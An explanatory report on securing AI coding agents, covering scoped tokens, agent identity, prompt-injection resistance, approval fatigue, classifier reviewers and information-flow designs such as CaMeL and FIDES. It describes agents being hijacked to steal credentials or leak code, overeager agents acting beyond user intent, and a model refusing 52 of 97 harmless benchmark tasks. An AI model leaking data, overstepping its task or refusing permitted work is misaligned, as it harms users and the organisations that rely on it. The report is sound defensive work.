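Suppose the coding agent on the example laptop has fixed a bug and needs to open a pull request, a proposed code change that other people normally review before it takes effect. The developer's personal token for the code host is valid for a year and grants write access to all 40 repositories the developer works on. The agent could read the token from the home folder and use it, and the code host would record the developer as the author of everything the agent did.

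A company could instead issue a token for the task:

1. The developer asks the agent to fix the bug in one repository.
2. The harness asks the company's authorisation server for access to that repository. It presents the developer's sign-in token and the agent's own short-lived credential.
3. The server checks that the developer and the agent may both write there. It issues a token that works only at the code host, allows the agent to push to one new branch and open a pull request, and expires after 15 minutes.
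4. The agent opens the pull request, and the code host records both the developer and the agent.

| | Long-lived personal token | Short-lived task token |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All 40 | One |
| Permitted actions | Read and write | Push to one new branch; open a pull request |
| Lifetime | One year, unless revoked | 15 minutes |
| Who can use a stolen copy | Anyone | Anyone until it expires, or nobody without the key if the token is tied to one |
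| What the log shows | The developer | The developer and the agent |
| Effect of revoking it | Breaks every tool that uses it | Stops this task |

Someone who steals the personal token after a month can use it for another 11 months, while a stolen task token works for at most 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes is still long enough to push harmful code to the branch, so the token's narrow scope matters more than its short lifetime against a fast attacker. Malware that stays on the laptop can also steal each new task token.

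Using the token can have effects beyond its scope. Many projects run automated tests when someone opens a pull request, so a build machine runs the agent's code. If that machine holds deployment credentials, a harmful change could reach them before anyone reviews it. The company should keep such credentials away from these tests and should not let the agent approve its own pull request.

Not every service can issue a token this narrow. If a code host's only permission is "write to repositories", the authorisation server cannot narrow the token further. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client describe the access it wants in more detail, but the service has to support it.

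### Why identity is harder to prove on a laptop

A valid signature shows that the caller can use a particular key. It shows that the caller is the coding agent only if no other program can use that key.

In a data centre, a management platform typically starts each workload in its own container, and SPIRE gets its evidence from the platform and the operating system, which the workload cannot easily alter. The evidence is weaker on the example laptop. If the agent is a Node.js script registered as "Node.js, under the developer's account", a malicious package will also match that description and may be able to copy the agent's key.

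MCP has a related weakness. A client can identify itself with the web address of a document that describes it, but any program can claim that public address. For a web application, the authorisation server can reduce the risk by sending the one-time code only to a website listed in the document. A desktop program often receives its code on localhost, where an impostor can also listen. The secret from step 3 of the MCP process doesn't help, because an impostor that starts the process creates its own secret.

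The developer would then see a familiar name on the consent screen and might approve the wrong program. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that the documents alone cannot prevent this. It recommends that authorisation servers show an extra warning for clients that use only localhost, and allows the servers to require more evidence of the program's identity.

A security chip can stop malware from copying a key, because the chip signs requests without revealing the key. Malware on the same laptop may still use the chip to sign requests, unless the operating system restricts which programs can do so. The chip is still useful, because the attacker loses access when someone removes the malware or turns off the laptop. An attacker with a copied key could continue from another computer until the company revoked the key.

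According to NIST's post, local agents also make it hard to keep a central register of agents and make people more likely to store static credentials in files. NIST recommends a hardened harness or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. A container helps with identity as well as confinement, because a launcher outside it can request a token for the program it has just started and keep the developer's longer-lived credentials out of the container. But if the launcher runs under the developer's account, malware in that account could start its own container and request a token the same way. The launcher therefore needs protection from the developer's other programs, for example by running as a system service that the company controls.

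### NIST's agent identity project

Booth and colleagues opened NIST's project in February 2026 with a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. They proposed applying existing identity standards to agents inside companies, including agents that develop and deploy software, and set aside external agents from untrusted sources for now. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples.

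The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November conference talk. NIST discussed themes from the responses in its August post. It described five practices that cause trouble:

- People share their own credentials with agents.
- Agents use long-lived keys and tokens.
- Permissions are too broad.
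- Agents run under local user accounts.
- Organisations rely too heavily on human approval, until people click "allow" by reflex.

NIST argued that these are old problems and that companies can do much to address them with existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. This is convincing for services in a data centre but less so for laptops, where, as NIST acknowledges, specialists have yet to agree on a standard way to deploy agents.

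In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series on agents, followed on 27 October. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE has also published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, and the page still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".)

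A token alone cannot settle many of the questions in the concept paper. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware or software, and how to enforce that. They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and convey what it intends to do, and how to link its actions to a human's approval in records that nobody can alter.

Internet standards groups are also working on agent identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that it was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, and that one session dealt with tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan also asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. A log that records both the developer and the agent helps an investigator, but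 it also gives the employer, and any outside service that receives the token, a detailed history of what the developer asked the agent to do.

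## Why is a valid permission not enough when the agent has been hijacked?

A valid permission shows that an agent may take an action, but not that its user wants it to. Zero trust checks who is making a request and whether policy allows it. An agent under prompt injection passes both checks because it has the right identity, a genuine token and a request within its permissions. The injection has changed only the reason for the request, which neither check examines.

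*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, an Agentic Mesh article in a newsletter about company agents, quotes a warning from Anthropic's guide that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". The article argues that identity checks and lists of approved tools don't establish whether a particular action belongs to the current task. A bribed or deceived employee can also misuse valid access, but few employees would follow an instruction just because it appeared in a bug report, as an agent might.

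### Which hijacked actions would a narrower permission stop?

Suppose the coding agent on the example laptop has to fix a bug, and the bug report contains an injection. The agent works in a container that holds only the project folder. It has the 15-minute token from the pull request example and permission to read and comment on that one bug report, rather than the developer's full access.

| What the hijacked agent tries to do | Does the task need this access? | Result with the narrower permission |
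|---|---|---|
| Open the developer's cloud credentials | No | Stopped |
| Delete a production database | No | Stopped |
| Push code to another repository | No | Stopped |
| Hide a security flaw in the bug fix | Yes | Allowed, though a reviewer may notice |
| Run a harmful program as one of the project's tests | Yes | Allowed, but only inside the container |
| Copy confidential code into a comment that customers can read | Yes | Allowed |

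Narrowing the permission keeps credentials from being stolen and the database from being lost, which are probably the worst outcomes here. In many frightening accounts of hijacked agents, then, part of the problem is that the agent had too much access. But any permission that lets the agent edit the code to fix the bug also lets it make bad edits.

Agentic Mesh proposes authorizing each action separately. A component outside the agent, which the article calls a Trust Authority, issues a short-lived grant for one operation, such as running the unit tests in one repository for the next five minutes. The grant records the user, the task and any limits on the action. A separate executor checks the grant before carrying out the operation. If the agent delegates part of the task, the second agent gets its own narrower grant instead of inheriting the first agent's access.

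This would limit what a hijacked agent can do, but some attacks would still work. The tests may run code that the agent has just written, so the five-minute grant lets the agent run any program it puts there. To stop the leak in the comment, the Trust Authority would have to check what the text contains and who can read it. It would also need to get the purpose of the task from the user, since a hijacked agent could give any purpose the attacker chose.

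Narrow permissions help least with broad tasks. An assistant asked to "deal with this morning's email" needs permission to read messages from strangers and write to almost anyone. Some of these tasks need rules that track where data and instructions came from, which ordinary permissions do not record.

### An employee who pasted the attacker's prompt

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which the attacker's instructions reached the agent through the user. A researcher sent an employee what appeared to be a colleague's request to run a prompt, and the employee started Claude Code with it. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one step was to read cloud credentials and send them outside the company. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

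Nothing about this looked anomalous, because a real employee had started the agent and it could already read the file. Anthropic's defences within the model check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. A permission prompt would have gone to the same employee, who had just agreed to run the instructions. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, although a careful one might have asked why the task involved credentials.

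The 24 successes show how reliably an attack can work once someone has found the right wording. They are not a general success rate for phishing, because the exercise repeated one prompt that had already fooled one person.

A narrower permission could have stopped this action too. Anthropic concluded that the only dependable defences were keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and using egress controls.

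The prompt remained dangerous afterwards. When the researchers shared it on Slack, the company's chat service, a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The researchers added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Logs may not help investigators much when an agent has been hijacked. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log just records a successful, authorised call.

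### How well do models resist injections?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Models have become much harder to hijack since then, but attackers who can keep trying still sometimes succeed.

Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, succeeded on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures, the figure was 5% to 6%. In June, Claude Fable 5 reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on coding tasks to 0.41%, from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release).

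OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of injections in OpenAI's own automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public contests, however, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5%, or about one scenario in twelve, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, and their figures cover different numbers of attempts.

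Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, calls it the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. But in a separate behavioural audit, the model was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. An attacker who can pass as the user, or as someone with the user's approval, may not need to hide an instruction in a web page.

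#### How small rates add up

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success rate per attempt | After 15 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 1% | 9.5% |

Making a model ten times harder to hijack means that an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Those attempts can take little effort, because an attacker can put text in hundreds of repositories, bug reports and emails, and many agents may read each one. Agentic Mesh describes a test from Anthropic's guide for judging whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. A 128-bit random token passes because guessing it is impossible in practice, but a model with a 0.1%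 failure rate only makes hijacking tedious.

Independence means that the result of one attempt does not change the odds of another. The figures for Opus 4.7 don't quite fit this assumption, since a rate of 0.1% would give 9.5% after 100 attempts, not 5% to 6%. Rounding could explain the gap, because a rate of 0.055% would give about 5.4%. Some test scenarios probably also resist nearly every attack, so repeating attempts at them achieves little.

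The assumption fails more clearly when an attacker reuses the same text. Imagine 1,000 attack texts, of which one always works against a particular model and the rest never do. A text chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of success, and sending it 100 times does not improve that chance. But if a company runs 1,000 agents on that model and they all read the one text that works, the attacker hijacks all of them. If the attempts were independent and had the same average success rate, the attacker would typically hijack only one or two. Real attacks fall between these extremes. The phishing prompt that worked 24 times out of 25 was close to the text that always works.

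Attackers who learn from each failure do better than the formula predicts. Defenders can also do better than predicted by noticing failed attempts and blocking their source, but only if some part of the system records those attempts.

### Does it help to ask the user?

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

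A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests closely. A plan arrives once and describes the whole job, while requests to run single commands can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work.

Anthropic tested how closely 1,053 paid professional testers paid attention to permission requests. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

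The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which could have made them more careful. These conditions less easily explain the decline during the session, which fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests that have nearly always been safe.

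Many users also disable permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can catch an agent that slowly drifts from its task. It is less useful against a hijacked agent, which may need only one command to leak a file.

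### Can a second model approve actions instead?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews potentially harmful actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Text on a web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent cannot use explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action. A separate filter scans incoming content for injections and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

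The classifier tries to catch what ordinary authorisation misses by comparing each action with what the user asked for. For example, if a user says "clean up old branches", the classifier should stop the agent from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop.

Anthropic first tested the system on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user wanted. The system missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The system also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

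A harsher test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 128 scenarios based on four routine maintenance tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code approves some kinds of action without review, such as edits to files inside the project. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that did reach it.

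The scenarios varied in how specific their instructions were, and people can reasonably disagree about what a vague instruction permits. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate for everyday use, and the 17% doesn't reliably show how the classifier handles vague instructions about shared systems.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier using some of the results from tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate in those tests fell from 12% to 7%. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

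Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work.

#### Tests against injections

The 17% figure concerns overeager agents, not hijacked ones, so it does not measure how well auto mode stops prompt injection. To measure that, Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

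Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger because the attempts repeated 72 scenarios rather than testing 720 different attacks. The attackers had also developed their texts against Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the newer models.

Most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Without auto mode or any other permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had little to catch. An automated reviewer made a clearer difference in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer and a more resistant model, GPT-6 Astra.

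Two imperfect checks can be strong together. If an injection steers the agent in 0.1% of attempts and the classifier misses 7% of the resulting actions, about one attempt in 14,000 succeeds. This estimate assumes the two failures are independent, but an attack that disguises theft as a normal part of the task could fool both the agent and the classifier.

The phishing exercise is the clearest example of a shared weakness, because a classifier that reads the user's messages to learn what the user wants would have found the harmful request there, apparently authorised. Anthropic now gives auto mode a category of "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who still wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

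The classifier no longer has to work out the user's intent for these actions, but it still has to recognise them. In Anthropic's original tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, many of which used disguised commands.

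## Can access rules take account of where an instruction came from?

Access rules can take account of where an instruction came from, but only if software outside the model tracks the source. The model receives the user's request and a stranger's bug report as one stream of text. Several designs therefore label each piece of text with its source and limit what the agent may do after reading something a stranger wrote. Given the same labels, such a rule always gives the same result, unlike a second model that judges each action. However, these rules block some legitimate work, and labels are easy to lose.

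### Checking each action at a gateway

The simplest rules are based on the action, regardless of where the instruction came from. A policy enforcement point between the agent and its tools can inspect which tool the agent is calling, with what arguments, and for which task and user. OpenAI calls this component an action gateway.

The gateway needs to know the task because an agent can stay within every limit and still do something it wasn't asked to do. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. If the vendor is approved and the price is under the payment limit, nothing stops the agent from renewing, even though nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

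Suppose the developer on the example laptop asks the coding agent to fix the bug in issue 214, and a gateway in front of the issue-tracker server applies this policy:

1. The agent may read issues in the same project.
2. It may comment on issue 214 if only employees can see the comment.
3. A comment on issue 214 that customers can see needs the developer's approval.
4. The gateway refuses everything else.

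The agent fixes the bug and calls the comment tool with issue number 214, the visibility "employees only" and a summary of the fix. The gateway confirms that the developer started this task and that it concerns issue 214. Rule 2 covers the call, so the gateway forwards it.

Suppose the bug report contains a prompt injection, and the agent tries to paste source code into issue 90, which the public can read. The agent's identity and token are the same as before. No rule allows a comment on issue 90, so the gateway refuses the call and logs the attempt.

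The gateway has to be the only route to the tracker. OpenAI warns that an agent with a shell and unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. On this laptop, the agent could call the tracker directly if it could read the tracker's token, so the gateway should hold the token where the agent can't read it. Policies also go out of date. An update may give a read-only connector the ability to change data, and OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until someone responsible has reviewed them.

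A policy like this cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as a harmful code edit, because the gateway has no record that the instruction came from an untrusted source.

### Barring dangerous combinations

One remedy is to keep an agent from having certain capabilities at the same time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the most dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Attackers can trick an agent that has all three into sending them the data. The coding agent on the example laptop has all three.

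Users can create the trifecta without noticing, because MCP encourages them to combine tools from different makers. For example, one tool might read email from strangers, another might open company documents, and a third might fetch web pages, with no vendor having reviewed the three together. GitHub's MCP server had the trifecta by itself, since it could read issues filed by anyone, open private repositories and publish pull requests.

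Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check that validates them. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers an agent that deletes a database as well as one that leaks it.

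| Property given up | Meta's email assistant | The coding agent on the example laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Reads only text by approved authors |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Runs in a test environment | Works in a container without credentials or confidential code |
| Changes and outside communication | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Proposes changes, which the developer reviews and applies |

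For its example of a fast internal coding agent, Meta suggests using filters to check who wrote each piece of data before the agent sees it, and having people review the cases where the filters were wrong.

The rule depends on what counts as sensitive. An agent that maintains a public open-source project may hold no private data, but a stranger's bug report could still lead it to add a back door that reaches every user. The rule covers this case only if the project itself counts as a sensitive system. Meta also allows an agent's properties to change partway through. For example, an agent can research on the internet and then lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. But any text injected during the research stays in the agent's context, so the agent must also lose the ability to change those systems.

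In June 2026, OpenAI adopted a version of this approach for ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker (Willison, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). A prompt injection can still reach the model and distort its answer. OpenAI's security chief described the mode as a trade-off for people at elevated risk, and Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

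These rules apply the same restrictions throughout a session, so an agent that might read untrusted text loses a capability even in sessions where it reads none.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, applies the limits to individual pieces of data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on bringing the method to agents, describes it in three steps:

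1. **Label the data.** Every piece of data gets an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as a list of people who may read it.
2. **Combine the labels.** Anything derived from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels.
3. **Check before acting.** Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

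*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines the method mathematically. Labels are ordered from less to more restrictive, and the combination of two labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. For lists of readers, the combination is the intersection, since only people who may read both sources may read something made from them.

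Microsoft illustrates this with an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. After the agent reads both messages, the label on its draft reply is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't send the draft to Marco on its own, which prevents an accidental leak even though no attacker is involved. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

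Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are trusted, which stops an injection from causing the action. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is among its permitted readers, which limits what an injection can leak.

Labels that record where text came from are hard to track through a model, because nobody can say for certain which parts of its context influenced an answer. The safe choice is to give the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. One email from a stranger then makes every later decision untrusted, so the agent can do little for the rest of the session.

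### How CaMeL and FIDES keep the planner clean

The two best-known designs keep potentially misleading text away from the model that decides what to do. Both build on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting:

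1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, a program that runs the code line by line, fetches the notes and stores them in a variable. The privileged model never sees what they contain.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the document's name.
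4. The interpreter records that both values came from the notes.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the address against the user's policy. It sends the document to a known address and can ask the user about an unknown one.

An injection in the notes can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it could still replace Bob's address with the attacker's. Willison's original pattern had no defence against that, so CaMeL adds steps 4 and 5 to address it.

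FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner decide one step at a time. The planner sees the data a tool returns unless that data would make its context less trusted. In that case, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner's next step depends on what the emails say, so it has the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question and sees only the answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the details into a fixed format, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. A hostile email could still cause a false yes or a wrong date, but it could hardly pass an instruction to the planner through a yes-or-no answer.

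#### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with injections planted in the data. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The first five rows give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
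|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every injection, with or without FIDES's variables. The variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, but the agent still completed far fewer tasks than one with no protection. Travel tasks were the exception. The policy let most travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks did not make the agent without variables less useful, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

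The zeros show only that the checks work when the labels are right, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data won't know which fields future attacks will use. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's planted injections overwrote information the agent needed, making the user's task impossible. This flaw distorts scores measured under attack but not the completion rates in the table.

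CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), where they gave CaMeL to every agent in teams working on industrial tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

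Those averages hide a problem with the benchmark. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, which suggests that AgentDojo's fixed attacks no longer test the best models. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks.

#### What the guarantees leave out

Neither system guarantees a correct answer. An email containing injected instructions can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent will send it. Information can also leak through the agent's choices. If the agent contacts an outside service only when a secret document mentions a merger, anyone who can watch the service learns whether the document mentions one. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks, because blocking them would forbid almost any outside call after the agent had read something private.

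Designers also add exceptions to keep their systems usable, such as letting a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email trigger an action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of these designs, identifies such exceptions as the part a reviewer must examine most closely. Such an answer is harmless when it decides whether to create a calendar event, but not when it decides whether to approve a payment.

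### What reached products in 2026

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. When the agent reads a report containing a prompt injection, its session becomes untrusted. The injection causes it to open a file of secrets, which the policy allows, and the session also becomes private. When the agent tries to post the secrets in a public comment, the framework blocks the call because the session contains private data. It would also block the agent from overwriting a file, because the session contains untrusted text. The framework can block both actions even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

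The released framework treats a tool's output as trusted and public by default, so if a developer forgets to label a tool, its untrusted or private output can get past the access rules. A single bug report also makes the rest of the run untrusted, unless the developer hides untrusted text in variables.

Coding agents have begun to use labels too. GitHub's MCP server can now attach them to its results, and an experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, enforces policies based on them. Microsoft reports that a session that has read both an outsider's issue and a private repository can't post publicly without review. A session that stays within public repositories, or within private ones, isn't interrupted. This is more precise than the Rule of Two, since the agent loses a capability only when it has actually read the dangerous combination. The Copilot setting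 covers only some of GitHub's tools. Microsoft has also published an open-source gateway for other MCP servers, but someone has to write a labelling function and write or choose a policy for each tool.

Research systems have reduced how much these rules limit an agent's usefulness. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call immediately before it runs. It derives the agent's permissions from the user's authenticated request, and nothing the model writes can expand them. It also records the source of each argument separately, so an untrusted message body does not make a trusted recipient's address suspect.

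Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate outright in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced the task completion rate by at most three percentage points. Most of the gain in security came from comparing each action's effects with the request. But the researchers proved their formal guarantee for a stricter configuration than the one they tested. The tested version could restore some calls that the strict one would have blocked, which probably helps explain why task completion fell so little.

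### Where labels get lost

A label protects only while it stays attached to the data, and agents move text through many places that cannot store labels.

#### Saved memory and project files

Many agents save notes for later sessions. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's web page on Monday and saves the page's advice about the project as a fact, then loads that note on Tuesday. If the software treats memory as trusted, it gives the stranger's advice the same authority as the agent's own notes, and nothing in Tuesday's session looks untrusted. This is called memory poisoning. Anthropic warns that an injection in saved memory, or in an instruction file that the agent reads at startup, returns every time the agent starts.

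In the model Costa and colleagues describe, data written to storage keeps its label, but an ordinary text file has no place to store one. Li and colleagues record a source for each memory record, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, counts updating memory among the actions that untrusted data should not influence. A simpler precaution is to label all saved notes as untrusted, but then the agent would be treated as untrusted from the start of each day.

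Project files raise a similar problem. GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted. That is a reasonable default for code that colleagues wrote and reviewed, but private repositories also contain copied documentation, outside packages and text that customers sent. An injection in any of these would also be labeled as trusted.

The user's messages normally count as trusted too. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted in an attacker's prompt, so the labels would have marked the attacker's instructions as the user's.

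#### Trust between agents

Large tasks are often divided between a coordinating agent and several specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an injection can pass through such a team even when CaMeL protects every agent. Their coordinator had a database agent fetch information about job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an injection, which the coordinator and the database agent correctly handled as data, without changing their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as a request from its user, and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

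The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also proved that whenever an agent can use the result of one call to write its instructions for the next, as ordinary delegation requires, some request will let untrusted data change what the team does.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels when they pass between agents, and the receiving agent's planner never has access to their contents. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

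Most multi-agent systems have no such protection. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent can make a system safer by reading untrusted text and returning only structured facts, but that it creates a new route for injections if other agents trust its output more than they would the raw text. Trusting a message because it comes from another agent in the same system repeats the mistake of trusting traffic because it comes from inside the network.

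### Can anyone write the policy before the work begins?

The main objection to all these designs is that open-ended work, especially coding, is hard to describe in advance. A developer who asks for a bug fix doesn't know which files the agent will need. The agent runs a test, reads the error and decides what to try next, so untrusted text legitimately shapes almost every step. CaMeL is poorly suited to this kind of work because its planner writes the program before seeing any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output beforehand so the planner could write code to handle it.

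Some legitimate tasks also require an agent to follow instructions from outside. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved following instructions in a file, which the policy was meant to prevent. A coding agent does the same when it follows a library's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that cautious labels can stop agents from completing such tasks.

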